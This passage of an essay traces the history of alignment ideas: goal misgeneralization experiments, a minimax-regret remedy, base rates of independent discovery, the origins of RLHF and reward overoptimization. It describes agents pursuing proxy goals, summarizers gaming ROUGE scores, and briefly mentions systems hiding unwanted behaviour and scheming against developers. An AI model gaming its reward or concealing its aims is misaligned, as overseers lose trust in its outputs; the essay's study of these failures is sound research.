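Here τ is a record of everything the agent did, p(τ | R) is the chance of that record if the agent were pursuing goal R, and η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets a low reward in new conditions and, on average, p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ). If the reward is low but the device explanation fits better, the agent has lost its ability.

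The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. One behaviour went straight to where the goal used to be, and another wandered randomly until it crossed a familiar path. The calculation gave the first a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed and the second about 7%. The researchers had written both behaviours by hand as clear examples of each type, which makes the result less impressive. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. Nobody ran it on the coin agent, so the verdict on that agent is based on people watching what it did.

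Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that covers any learning system. They count a system as having a capability if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would bring it out. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in the new conditions but instead behaves consistently with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

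The boundary between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming can be unclear. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralization, because training had mostly involved innocent questions. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have rewarded such advice. In that case the ratings were at fault, which would make it specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

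### Where the experiments came from

These experiments have an unusually clear origin in alignment research. Two of the environments came from posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. Hubinger suggested a maze like the one in which Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the same corner throughout training, and Matthew Barnett suggested the keys and chests. The organizers of the AI Safety Camp, one of the project's alignment funders, brought the researchers together, and Shah and Hubinger advised them. Under the citation categories used for shortcut learning, the forum posts count as methods used and the 2019 distinction counts as an idea extended.

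Other contributions came from elsewhere. OpenAI researchers had built Procgen to study how well agents learn and generalize. Lee Sharkey, one of the team, thought of using it and came up with the coin test. The calculation about agents and devices came from earlier work at DeepMind. The team added it only after David Krueger joined, when a first version of the paper was already public, so the experiments didn't depend on the formal definition. Germany's public research foundation also supported Sharkey.

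### Applying the four tests

One agent described by Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did much worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards. Both are ordinary failures to generalize, and the older terms don't separate them. The difference affected the score, so the new term adds a useful distinction for agents like this one.

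The concept of goal misgeneralization works much less well for image classifiers. Shah and colleagues suggest that the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize hospitals could have the "misgeneralized goal" of detecting the hospital, and that a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow could have the goal of detecting snow. On this reading, almost any shortcut becomes a goal, and goal misgeneralization becomes another name for shortcut learning. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and say the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in systems that only label things.

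The comparison with underspecification has a different result, because the same underspecified training process could produce an agent that seeks coins, one that runs to the right, or one that stops playing competently when the scenery changes. It is useful to know that training leaves the choice open, but we can't tell from that which of the bad outcomes to worry about more.

The concept mostly fails at prediction. Shah and colleagues write that it doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal, only that both outcomes are possible. It gave no reason to expect agents to follow colour rather than shape. Research on which features networks learn most easily is more helpful for this, and Langosco and colleagues themselves cite Geirhos and colleagues when they explain why agents learn proxies.

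The term "goal misgeneralization" does add one prediction that the older terms don't, about how bad the failure will be. An agent that loses its abilities usually achieves little, but one that keeps them and has the wrong goal should produce worse results as it becomes more capable. The agent that followed the wrong bot is one confirmation, but there are few others. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so those examples are little evidence of how often it occurs.

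*Experiment.* The term's predecessors clearly pass this test, since the forum posts proposed experiments and the team ran them. The coin experiment closely resembles the one with stars and moons, so on its own it might not count for much. The experiment with keys and chests is less like anything in the work on shortcuts. The agent needs keys to open chests and learned to collect them for their own sake, whereas a shortcut would be a misleading clue to where the chests are.

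The remedy for the coin agent was more varied training data, which mainstream researchers would have tried anyway. Most of the other suggestions from Shah and colleagues are also general, such as training several models and asking a person whenever the models disagree. The exceptions are meant for a system that knows its behaviour is unwanted and hides it, and involve inspecting its internal workings or rewarding other models for exposing its flaws. These proposals do follow from thinking about competent systems with the wrong goal, since an image classifier that relies on snow isn't concealing anything. But the game-playing agents weren't concealing anything either, so the experiments on them don't show whether the proposals work.

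### A remedy based on regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether the concept leads to different remedies. It studies training in which only a few levels reveal the difference between the real goal and the proxy. For example, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner.

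Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the best possible score in 99% of mazes and loses at most 1 point in each of the others, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best may well produce this mouse, which could fail almost completely in a house where the cheese is never in the corner.

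Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against regret instead:

regret = best possible score on a level − score the agent achieved

A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that regret small. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can give it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret may be close to 1, so it has to learn to look for cheese. Choosing levels by highest regret instead of lowest score prevents the adversary from filling the training with impossible mazes, where regret is zero because no agent could do better.

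They proved that ordinary training can produce a misgeneralizing agent whenever the revealing levels are rare enough, as in the example. They also proved that if an agent's worst regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its score on any mixture of the available levels will be within that same amount of the best possible score. This second result assumes that the adversary can find or create revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them.

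In their experiments, ordinary training on the corner mazes failed until about 10% of levels were revealing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The most powerful version worked at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000. But it relied on a solver to calculate the best possible score exactly, and such solvers are rarely available outside simple games. When it had to estimate that score in a version of the keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

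How much credit the concept deserves for this remedy is debatable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that other researchers had developed to help agents learn faster and to make their abilities more robust. Even those methods have some connection to alignment, because Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, who are both known for their concern about AI risk, helped write the 2020 paper that introduced them. In a close mainstream parallel from 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to do as well as possible on whichever group of examples they handled worst, such as water birds photographed on land. The researchers were trying to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds, and they didn't need the concept of a goal.

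The mathematics is also familiar. The first proof considers the set of all agents whose average score is within a small amount ε of the best, and shows that some of them pursue the proxy. D'Amour and colleagues defined underspecification with the same kind of set. The separate concept gave researchers a reason to sort levels by whether they distinguish two goals, and to apply an existing method to the ones that do. It therefore passes the remedy test modestly, and achieved more than a new label would have.

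### Objections from outside and inside alignment

Hardly anyone disputes that goal misgeneralization is a kind of out-of-distribution failure, but people disagree about whether it needs its own name. The agent with the misleading bot shows that out-of-distribution failures can have very different consequences, which is a reason to distinguish between them. This makes the sceptic's case less persuasive, which is that researchers don't usually name each subset of a known problem and that a robot will naturally make mistakes in conditions it never trained for.

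Some suspicion of new alignment terms is reasonable, given the field's record. In a 2023 post, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that safety researchers who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, tend to be isolated from the rest of that field and have reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research. One of his examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. He considered the safety community's work on it very similar to older work on disentanglement, which tries to get networks to represent separate features separately. A reader commented that the same thing happens in research on how AI systems could learn human values.

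Casper's criticism doesn't easily apply to goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues cite the work on shortcuts and underspecification, explain how theirs differs, and call the existing research largely complementary. Even if they renamed an old idea, they knew about the earlier work. The criticism applies better to people who learn the term from a forum and never look at the older papers.

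Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, objects to the name for a different reason. He complains that "misgeneralization" doesn't fit a primate that invents condoms, and worries more broadly that people use the term for two separate problems. Suppose developers train an AI to make people happy. It might learn a slightly wrong idea of happiness, one that allows for keeping everyone permanently drugged. Or it might never pursue happiness at all, but have a mixture of other goals that happened to produce happy people during training. Developers would need to convey the right concept to solve the first problem, and get the AI to care about that concept in particular to solve the second. Soares fears that people who confuse the two will assume that a cleverer AI would understand what we meant and so behave well. He is accusing his colleagues of the jingle fallacy (using one name for two things)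 rather than the jangle fallacy (using two names for one thing). One of the researchers behind the coin experiment replied that drugging everyone would count as a badly specified reward if it scored well in training, so their definition covers only the second problem.

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, goes further and regrets the whole effort to express alignment ideas in machine learning terms, including his own 2022 paper. He thinks it wasted time and sometimes left alignment researchers more confused, and gives goal misgeneralization as an example. The term implies that there was a correct way to generalize, but he thinks the real difficulty is that "correct" has no clear meaning here. He also argues that alignment concepts turned out to describe language models better than the mainstream ones did. In the older mainstream view, developers gave a system its goal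 by writing a reward function, so it made little sense to talk of telling an AI what to do in plain English. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, also made little sense in that view, but both ideas are now commonplace.

These examples support Ngo's general point better than his point about goal misgeneralization. Plain-English instructions and situational awareness are separate ideas, and their success doesn't show that the original version of inner misalignment, with its internal search, describes language models well. The idea of instructing a machine in ordinary terms also wasn't confined to alignment, since Minsky had predicted something like it in 1984. Ngo's objection to the word "misgeneralization" may also weaken his case, because if training leaves open which of several behaviours is correct, the problem is very close to underspecification,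 a mainstream idea. In the yellow gem example, training didn't establish whether the line's shape was what mattered.

The history of the term also counts somewhat against Ngo's view. While the idea was about daemons, it gave people little to test, and researchers made it testable by describing it in terms of rewards, levels and changed conditions. Ngo could reply that experiments on a mouse in a maze reveal little about the systems that originally worried people. But he accepts that mainstream researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise, and he is less sure of his view when it comes to Owain Evans's work. Evans studies what language models can infer from scattered facts in their training data, which he calls "out-of-context reasoning". Ngo thinks that describing this alignment concern in machine learning terms has helped Evans and others do interesting experiments.

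## Judging whether the finding would have come anyway

Alignment researchers clearly led the work on goal misgeneralization, but mainstream researchers might have made the same finding a few years later without them. We can't observe whether they would have, so the best starting point is the base rate at which scientists in general make the same discovery independently. Details of the particular case can then raise or lower the estimate.

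### How often scientists duplicate each other's work

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took it as evidence that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. Robert Merton later assembled 264 such cases. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and ten or more years apart in about a third. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 conclusion that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. Merton's examples included Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who left many findings unpublished, which other people later rediscovered.

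We can't learn from either list how often discoveries are duplicated. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, the lists show that duplication is possible, but nobody counted the discoveries that had no duplicate. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, also notes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom came closer to measuring how often scientists are beaten to a result. He surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966, and 63% said it had happened to them at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, Clancy estimates that the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. This is compatible with the 63% figure, since a scientist who ran that risk on 40 projects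 would have about a 63% chance of being beaten at least once.

The most careful count of independent duplicate findings comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished structure in a shared database. The database keeps the structure confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for cases in which a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, and so could not have copied it. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects in the database. The method detects only short gaps, normally less than six months between the two releases, and it leaves out near-ties and teams that were scooped before they finished.

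Bikard used citations instead. If later authors keep citing the same two papers side by side in the same brackets, the papers probably report the same finding. An algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The two papers in a pair usually appeared close together in time, often in the same issue of a journal. The number of pairs is less than 0.1% of the number of papers, but this greatly underestimates how common shared findings are, because the algorithm can only recognize a pair if both papers attract enough citations.

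Clancy turns these rates into a rough answer to the question that matters here, which is how long the world would have waited:

chance that nobody else publishes the finding within T years = (1 − p)^T

Here p is the chance that someone else publishes it in any one year.

| Chance per year that someone else publishes it | Still missing after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
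| 2.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

If the rates from the surveys and the database apply, most findings would still be undiscovered after 20 years. But the formula assumes that p stays the same from year to year and is the same for every finding. Both assumptions are doubtful for machine learning, where the number of researchers has grown quickly and some topics are very crowded.

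### Why the rates differ so much

Important findings have more duplicates. In the protein database, structures that teams raced to solve received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Promise seems to lead to competition more than the reverse. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that structures that looked more promising beforehand attracted more competitors, who also finished faster. Clancy concludes that the discoveries vulnerable to being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

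Goal misgeneralization mattered mainly to people who were already worried about capable systems. If the finding looked unimportant to everyone else, p was probably closer to 2.5% than to 25%, at least until companies began selling AI agents.

The rate also depends on how broadly we describe the finding. Many people independently discovered that a learned rule can fail when conditions change, but far fewer, perhaps nobody, would have built a game in which an agent hoards keys it no longer needs. Narrow findings are sometimes duplicated, though. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the peculiar sequence of fractions now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their books came out in 1712 and 1713.

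Scientists who read that someone has solved a problem usually work on something else, so the absence of a later rediscovery is weak evidence that the finding wouldn't have come anyway. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race after doing their experiments but before depositing a protein structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. The Teams that lost before depositing also often added further structures or wrote more about what the protein does, so their papers no longer looked like duplicates.

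Wars partly get around this problem because they stop scientists on opposing sides from reading each other's work. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics became less similar. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem, then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Clancy treats such cases as evidence that a discovery can remain possible for decades without anyone making it.

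Even Merton, the leading advocate of the view that discoveries are inevitable, accepted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that this holds only under conditions nobody had properly identified. We know about the scientists who solved a problem, but seldom how many others tried and failed. A problem that five groups solved might have needed 50 groups working on it. If funders had paid for only one group to avoid duplication, the discovery might not have happened.

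### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

In 2024 Wentworth asked LessWrong readers for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One reader suggested general relativity. The mathematician David Hilbert reached its final equations at almost the same time as Einstein, but he had been following Einstein's work on the theory, so his success is poor evidence that the theory would have come without Einstein. Another reader suggested the round Earth. Greek writers argued for it in the fourth century BC, while Chinese astronomers, who could observe the same sky, still held that the Earth was flat when Jesuits brought them the idea some two thousand years later.

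Such cases are hard to confirm. When a field takes up a discovery quickly, nobody else gets the chance to make it, so we can't tell how long they would have taken. We can see how long rediscovery takes if the field ignores the original, but then the original may have changed very little, as one of Wentworth's readers pointed out about Mendel. Barbara McClintock's work is less clear-cut. In the 1940s she inferred from crosses of maize plants that some genes move around, and most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Her discovery was well ahead of its time, but it's uncertain how much sooner anyone accepted moving genes because of her.

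Wei Dai's 2003 message about the analogy with evolution may have had as little effect as Mendel's paper. If so, the people who restated the idea in 2016 and 2019 deserve more credit than we would give them based on dates alone. Merton similarly defended repeated discoveries because a scientific community often misses a finding the first time, and each repetition gives the finding another chance to be noticed. So even a plain restatement of a known failure can be useful if it reaches people who missed the original.

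### Checking whether two findings were independent

Base rates are only a starting point. When two groups publish similar findings, we can also look for ways one could have learned from the other.

- **Dates.** Find out when each group started and when it first made the result public, including talks, forum posts and preprints. In one of Hill and Stein's races, a team in Leiden collected its data seven months before a team in Irvine, California, but deposited its structure a week later and released it two months later. By publication date alone, Leiden would look like a possible imitator.
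- **People.** Check for shared authors, advisers and students. Shah advised Langosco's team and also led the work at DeepMind, so their two papers on goal misgeneralization can't count as independent discoveries.
- **Employers and places.** People in the same building hear about each other's work long before it appears.
- **Talks and online discussion.** Conference programmes, acknowledgements and comment threads can show that one group had heard of the idea.
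- **Funding.** A shared funder may have suggested the topic to both groups or introduced them to each other.

Each of these shows only that there was an opportunity for contact. Shared details are better evidence of influence, because two groups are unlikely to use the same unusual example or make the same avoidable mistake by coincidence. A citation doesn't settle whether there was influence either. The Leiden team discussed the Irvine paper in its article, but learned of it only while the article was under review. Among the losing papers in Hill and Stein's data, fewer than 14% cited the winner when the gap was under a month, but 64% did when it was over eight months.

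These checks are hard to apply to alignment research because so many of its members know each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, friends and homes in a few cities. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Two alignment groups that report the same finding should therefore count as one source unless good evidence shows that they worked separately.

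When alignment and mainstream researchers have little contact, it is more plausible that two similar findings were independent, and less likely that the alignment version influenced anyone outside the field. In the same article, some language researchers echo Casper's complaint about interpretability, saying that newcomers avoid the established conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. When David Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

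In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured a related division. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each by its keywords, and mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one community to the other. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.

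When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the paths, close to the 88.1% with the real labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many coauthors, which would be true whatever the labels were. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

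The study can't settle whether alignment research is isolated from mainstream machine learning, because it compares safety with ethics. A safety researcher might never write a paper with an ethicist but often work with robustness researchers. The data also leave out preprints and forum posts, and co-authorship doesn't show what people read. To test the disputed cases, someone would have to repeat the analysis with alignment researchers on one side and researchers on generalization or reinforcement learning on the other.

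Another test uses pairs of simultaneous discoveries. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx studied whether location affects which academic findings companies use. Universities in different places produce different research, so they compared cases in which two places had produced the same discovery. Inventors at companies tended to overlook the version from outside the main centres of commercial research in their field. We could apply the same method to alignment by finding a forum post and a conference paper that make the same point in the same year, then counting how often later mainstream authors cite each. If they cited the paper far more often, that would suggest the post made little difference to them.

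### A worked case: learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, is probably the most commercially important technique to come out of alignment research. It is a good test case because the earlier work is easy to find and the person most responsible for RLHF has written about whether it would have been developed anyway.

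The central paper is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would explain the choices:

chance of preferring clip A to clip B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

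If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. An agent is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do backflips this way from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip.

Mainstream researchers had already developed most of the idea. The formula is a standard statistical model from 1952. By 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone were having people train a Tetris-playing program by signalling approval or disapproval. In 2011, Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had an expert compare a robot's behaviours, learned a scoring rule from the comparisons, and used it to choose what the robot tried next. The same year, Weiwei Cheng and colleagues in Germany worked on preferences because an earlier simulation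 of cancer treatment had needed to assign penalty points to a patient's death, and any number seemed arbitrary.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's. They described their main contribution as making it work with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, so that it could teach much more complex behaviour. The earlier systems mostly handled small problems or relied on features that researchers had chosen by hand.

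There had been little time for anyone else to try combining preferences with deep networks, because deep reinforcement learning had become practical only a few years earlier, after DeepMind's work on Atari games. To judge whether someone else would have done it, it helps to check two other groups.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley presented a method for learning a simulated car's reward from comparisons in July 2017, a month after Christiano's paper came out, so copying is very unlikely. But their reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, and one of the team, Anca Dragan, also belonged to the alignment centre that Stuart Russell had founded at Berkeley in 2016. The paper is therefore better evidence that other researchers were arriving at the idea around the same time than that it would have appeared without alignment research.

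Work by Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg is better evidence. By 2016 the group was using simulated ratings to study how a translation system could learn from ratings of its output, and publishing the results. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Riezler collected human ratings of 800 translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions to improve a translation system. They published this 11 months after the 2017 paper and may have learned from it, but the group had chosen its direction before that paper existed, for reasons to do with translation.

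On this evidence, other researchers would probably have developed the basic method within about one to three years if alignment researchers had not. Its use in general-purpose assistants is harder to judge. Researchers with alignment motives at OpenAI spent from 2019 to 2022 applying it to larger and larger language models, and few other people had both the models and the interest in doing so. Companies would still have wanted models that followed instructions, but they might have relied for longer on training with example answers, which Google used in 2021.

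Some alignment researchers had criticized early RLHF work for making AI more profitable and so speeding up dangerous progress. Christiano replied in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, that the commercial effect was small because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He added that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it. He still thought the early work was valuable, because researchers need a basic solution before they can study where it fails. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that RLHF had mattered a great deal to ChatGPT and the investment that followed. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had a similar effect.

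Both sides have a consistency problem. If RLHF was bound to appear soon, the work did little harm, but it also gave safety researchers only a short head start. Christiano can answer that a year or two was worth more to a small research field than to the AI industry. Critics who blame RLHF for speeding up AI have to hold that nobody else would have developed it soon, in which case alignment researchers also deserve most of the credit for whatever good it did. The Heidelberg work makes it hard to defend the claim that nobody else would have developed the method soon, though it is easier to defend the claim that ChatGPT would have come later without the alignment researchers' work.

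Whatever the right estimate, none of this credit belongs to the analogies. Concern about alignment motivated the 2017 paper, which cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on systems whose objectives differ from ours. But Christiano reasoned that people can often recognize good behaviour that they can't specify, so we can train a system on their judgements. That argument doesn't depend on an analogy to evolution or a genie. A funder may well be right to count RLHF as a success for alignment research, but would be wrong to count it as evidence that analogies are productive.

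### Hindsight, interested witnesses and forgotten failures

Estimates like these are vulnerable to hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between British and Gurkha forces and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people he hadn't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. A reader who knows that preference learning worked will likewise see it as an obvious next step from Akrour's robot. The best protection is evidence from the time, such as grant applications, lists of open problems and predictions. For a new result, researchers can find out how surprising it is by describing the experiment to colleagues who haven't heard the outcome and asking what they expect.

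People who took part in a discovery are useful witnesses, but they have a stake in who gets credit. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in who had been first, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that questions of priority merely bored him. Freud also changed his account, crediting his colleague Josef Breuer with creating psychoanalysis in 1909 but concluding in 1914 that he was the true originator. Merton drew a rule of thumb from such cases, which was that a biographer who says their subject cared nothing for priority usually describes a priority dispute a few pages later.

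Someone accused of speeding up AI benefits from saying that others would have done the work anyway, whereas a grant applicant benefits from saying they wouldn't have. Christiano faced that accusation in 2023. He may be right, but his estimate deserves the same checks as a boast would. Scientists may also be poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists for the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, compared with about 3% in the database. If machine learning researchers overestimate this risk too, "three other groups were about to publish this" is a weaker argument than it sounds.

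People tend to study only the analogies that succeeded, which makes analogies look more useful than they are. They argue about evolution, wishes and Goodhart's law because each is linked to a well-known finding, and they forget the comparisons that filled forum threads for a month and led nowhere. Suppose 40 analogies each took a year of someone's time, and four of them brought a finding forward by two years. The average gain is two years if we count only those four, but 0.2 years if we count all 40. Mainstream research has forgotten failures too, so a fair comparison needs to include the failures on both sides.

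It is probably too late to recover a complete list of old analogies, but people could start recording new ones now. The new list would include Schneier and Raghavan's genie coefficient and an analogy from critics of alignment research, which Transformer also describes. The critics compare current studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with research from about 50 years ago on teaching language to apes, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. If people write down now what each analogy should lead to, and by when, they will be able to count the failures as well as the successes.

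## Dividing credit among several sources: reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization has more contributors than the other disputed findings. Social scientists described a version of it by the 1970s, and decision analysts explained another version in 2006. Researchers working on translation and summarization observed it in 2016 and 2017. Alignment researchers then classified its causes and measured it in detail. To divide the credit, we have to work out what each group added and how much the later work depended on the earlier work.

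### Campbell, Goodhart and the optimizer's curse

Goodhart's original statement was narrower than the adage. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording, about measures and targets, to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently and that Campbell was first. That order depends on which of Campbell's publications counts. Goodhart's paper came out after the 1969 one that Gao and colleagues cite but before the 1979 one that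 Manheim cites.

Campbell was mainly concerned with people who change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, such as a police force that records fewer crimes when politicians judge it by the crime rate. A reward model is fixed software, and its scores can become misleading without anyone corrupting it. So Campbell described a similar outcome, possibly with a different cause.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler came closer to the mathematics in 2006, when they described what they called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company is choosing between three projects that are all really worth 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so if the company picks that project, it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. This happens without anyone cheating,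 because the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was favourable. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust every estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, with the largest adjustments for the least reliable estimates.

### Better scores and worse writing

Developers of translation systems often use BLEU, an automatic score that counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained models to predict human translations, then refined them by reinforcement learning on a score similar to BLEU. For English to French, this raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. But human raters gave the translations an average of 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it, on a scale from 0 to 6.

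Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the raters saw only 500 examples, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. They left the refinement out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger collections of text. A change of 0.02 is too small to show that the translations got worse, so in this case the score rose without any visible benefit.

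Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained systems to summarize news articles and used ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. People then rated 100 summaries from each system for readability and relevance, on scales from 1 to 10, and these ratings showed a clear decline.

| What the system learned to do | ROUGE-1 score | Readability | Relevance |
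|---|---|---|---|
| Predict human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Maximize ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system that maximized ROUGE had the best automatic score and the worst human ratings. Its summary of an article about a racing driver broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary still scored 50.00, while a more readable summary of the same article scored 41.58. Rewarding a different version of ROUGE produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

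Paulus and colleagues had already warned that a system can game such scores, citing a 2016 study of dialogue systems. Their remedy was the combined training in the last row, which keeps the system's output close to ordinary human writing while training it to raise the score. They did not cite Campbell or Goodhart.

Other researchers soon knew about the failure. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the ROUGE-only system out of a comparison table, citing its poor readability in a footnote. Like the researchers who bred virtual creatures in the 1990s, these researchers mostly treated the failure as an obstacle to work around. They compared systems before and after training on the score but did not trace what happened in between.

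### From ROUGE to reward models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, connected this work to alignment. They replaced the automatic score with a reward model trained on human choices. They cite both the translation and the summarization paper among earlier work that used reinforcement learning on language.

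Their study contains early forms of two things that Gao and colleagues later used. One was a penalty for moving too far from the original language model:

reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is much more likely than the original to produce some odd phrase, the penalty lowers its reward for that phrase. The team took this idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for generating music and dialogue, so this remedy also has a mainstream source. The team also used a "mock labeler", a program trained on Amazon reviews to judge how positive a text was, so that it could test its method without paying people.

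Ziegler and colleagues also found that people can be poor judges. After 60,000 human comparisons, their summarization models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. The raters liked the results, perhaps because looking for copied sentences was a quick way to check accuracy.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the rise and fall using human judgments. They optimized several summarizers to different degrees against the same reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization increased further, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

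Stiennon and colleagues wrote that "this over-optimization also happens with ROUGE", and cited Paulus and colleagues. They checked this by generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they selected by ROUGE than by a reward model. Ryan Lowe, who worked on this project, had also worked on the 2016 dialogue study that Paulus and colleagues cited for their warning.

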